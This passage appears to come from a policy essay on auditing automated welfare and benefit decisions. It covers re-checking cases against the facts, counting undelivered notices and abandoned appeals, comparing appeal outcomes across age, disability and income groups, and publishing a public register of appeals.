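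Such an audit works only if the checkers go back to the facts. South Africa's grant tribunal instead repeats the original check. Checkers may have to ask people for payslips or talk to employers, which is expensive but manageable for 400 cases. They should also record errors that left people with too little, since an agency that looks only for overpayments will get a distorted picture of its system.

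*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) points out that bias audits in recruitment are no substitute for individual review. The same is true of other audits and of spot checks in general. The agency should correct the errors it finds in the sample and then look for other cases with the same cause.

It would need several other figures to find out where challenges fail:

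- The number of letters that came back undelivered and online notices that nobody opened, because those people had little chance to object.
- Unanswered calls and unfinished appeal forms, which show how many people tried to object and gave up.
- Corrections made after an informal query. In HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, these far outnumbered the formal reviews.
- The reason for each reversal. New evidence may affect one person, while a faulty rule probably affects many.
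- Appeals and reversals by age, disability, language and income, compared with the errors found in the audit for the same groups.
- The time until the person receives the money or the agency cancels the debt.

Audits are especially useful when they compare groups. If an audit finds the same error rate among older and younger people but older people appeal half as often, the agency has a problem with its appeal route. If both groups appeal equally often but older people win less often, the agency should examine how reviewers treat their evidence.

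*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Lawyers and journalists could use it to see whether an agency keeps reversing the same kind of decision without fixing the cause. The agency should publish its audit results alongside the appeals, so readers can also see how many errors nobody challenged.
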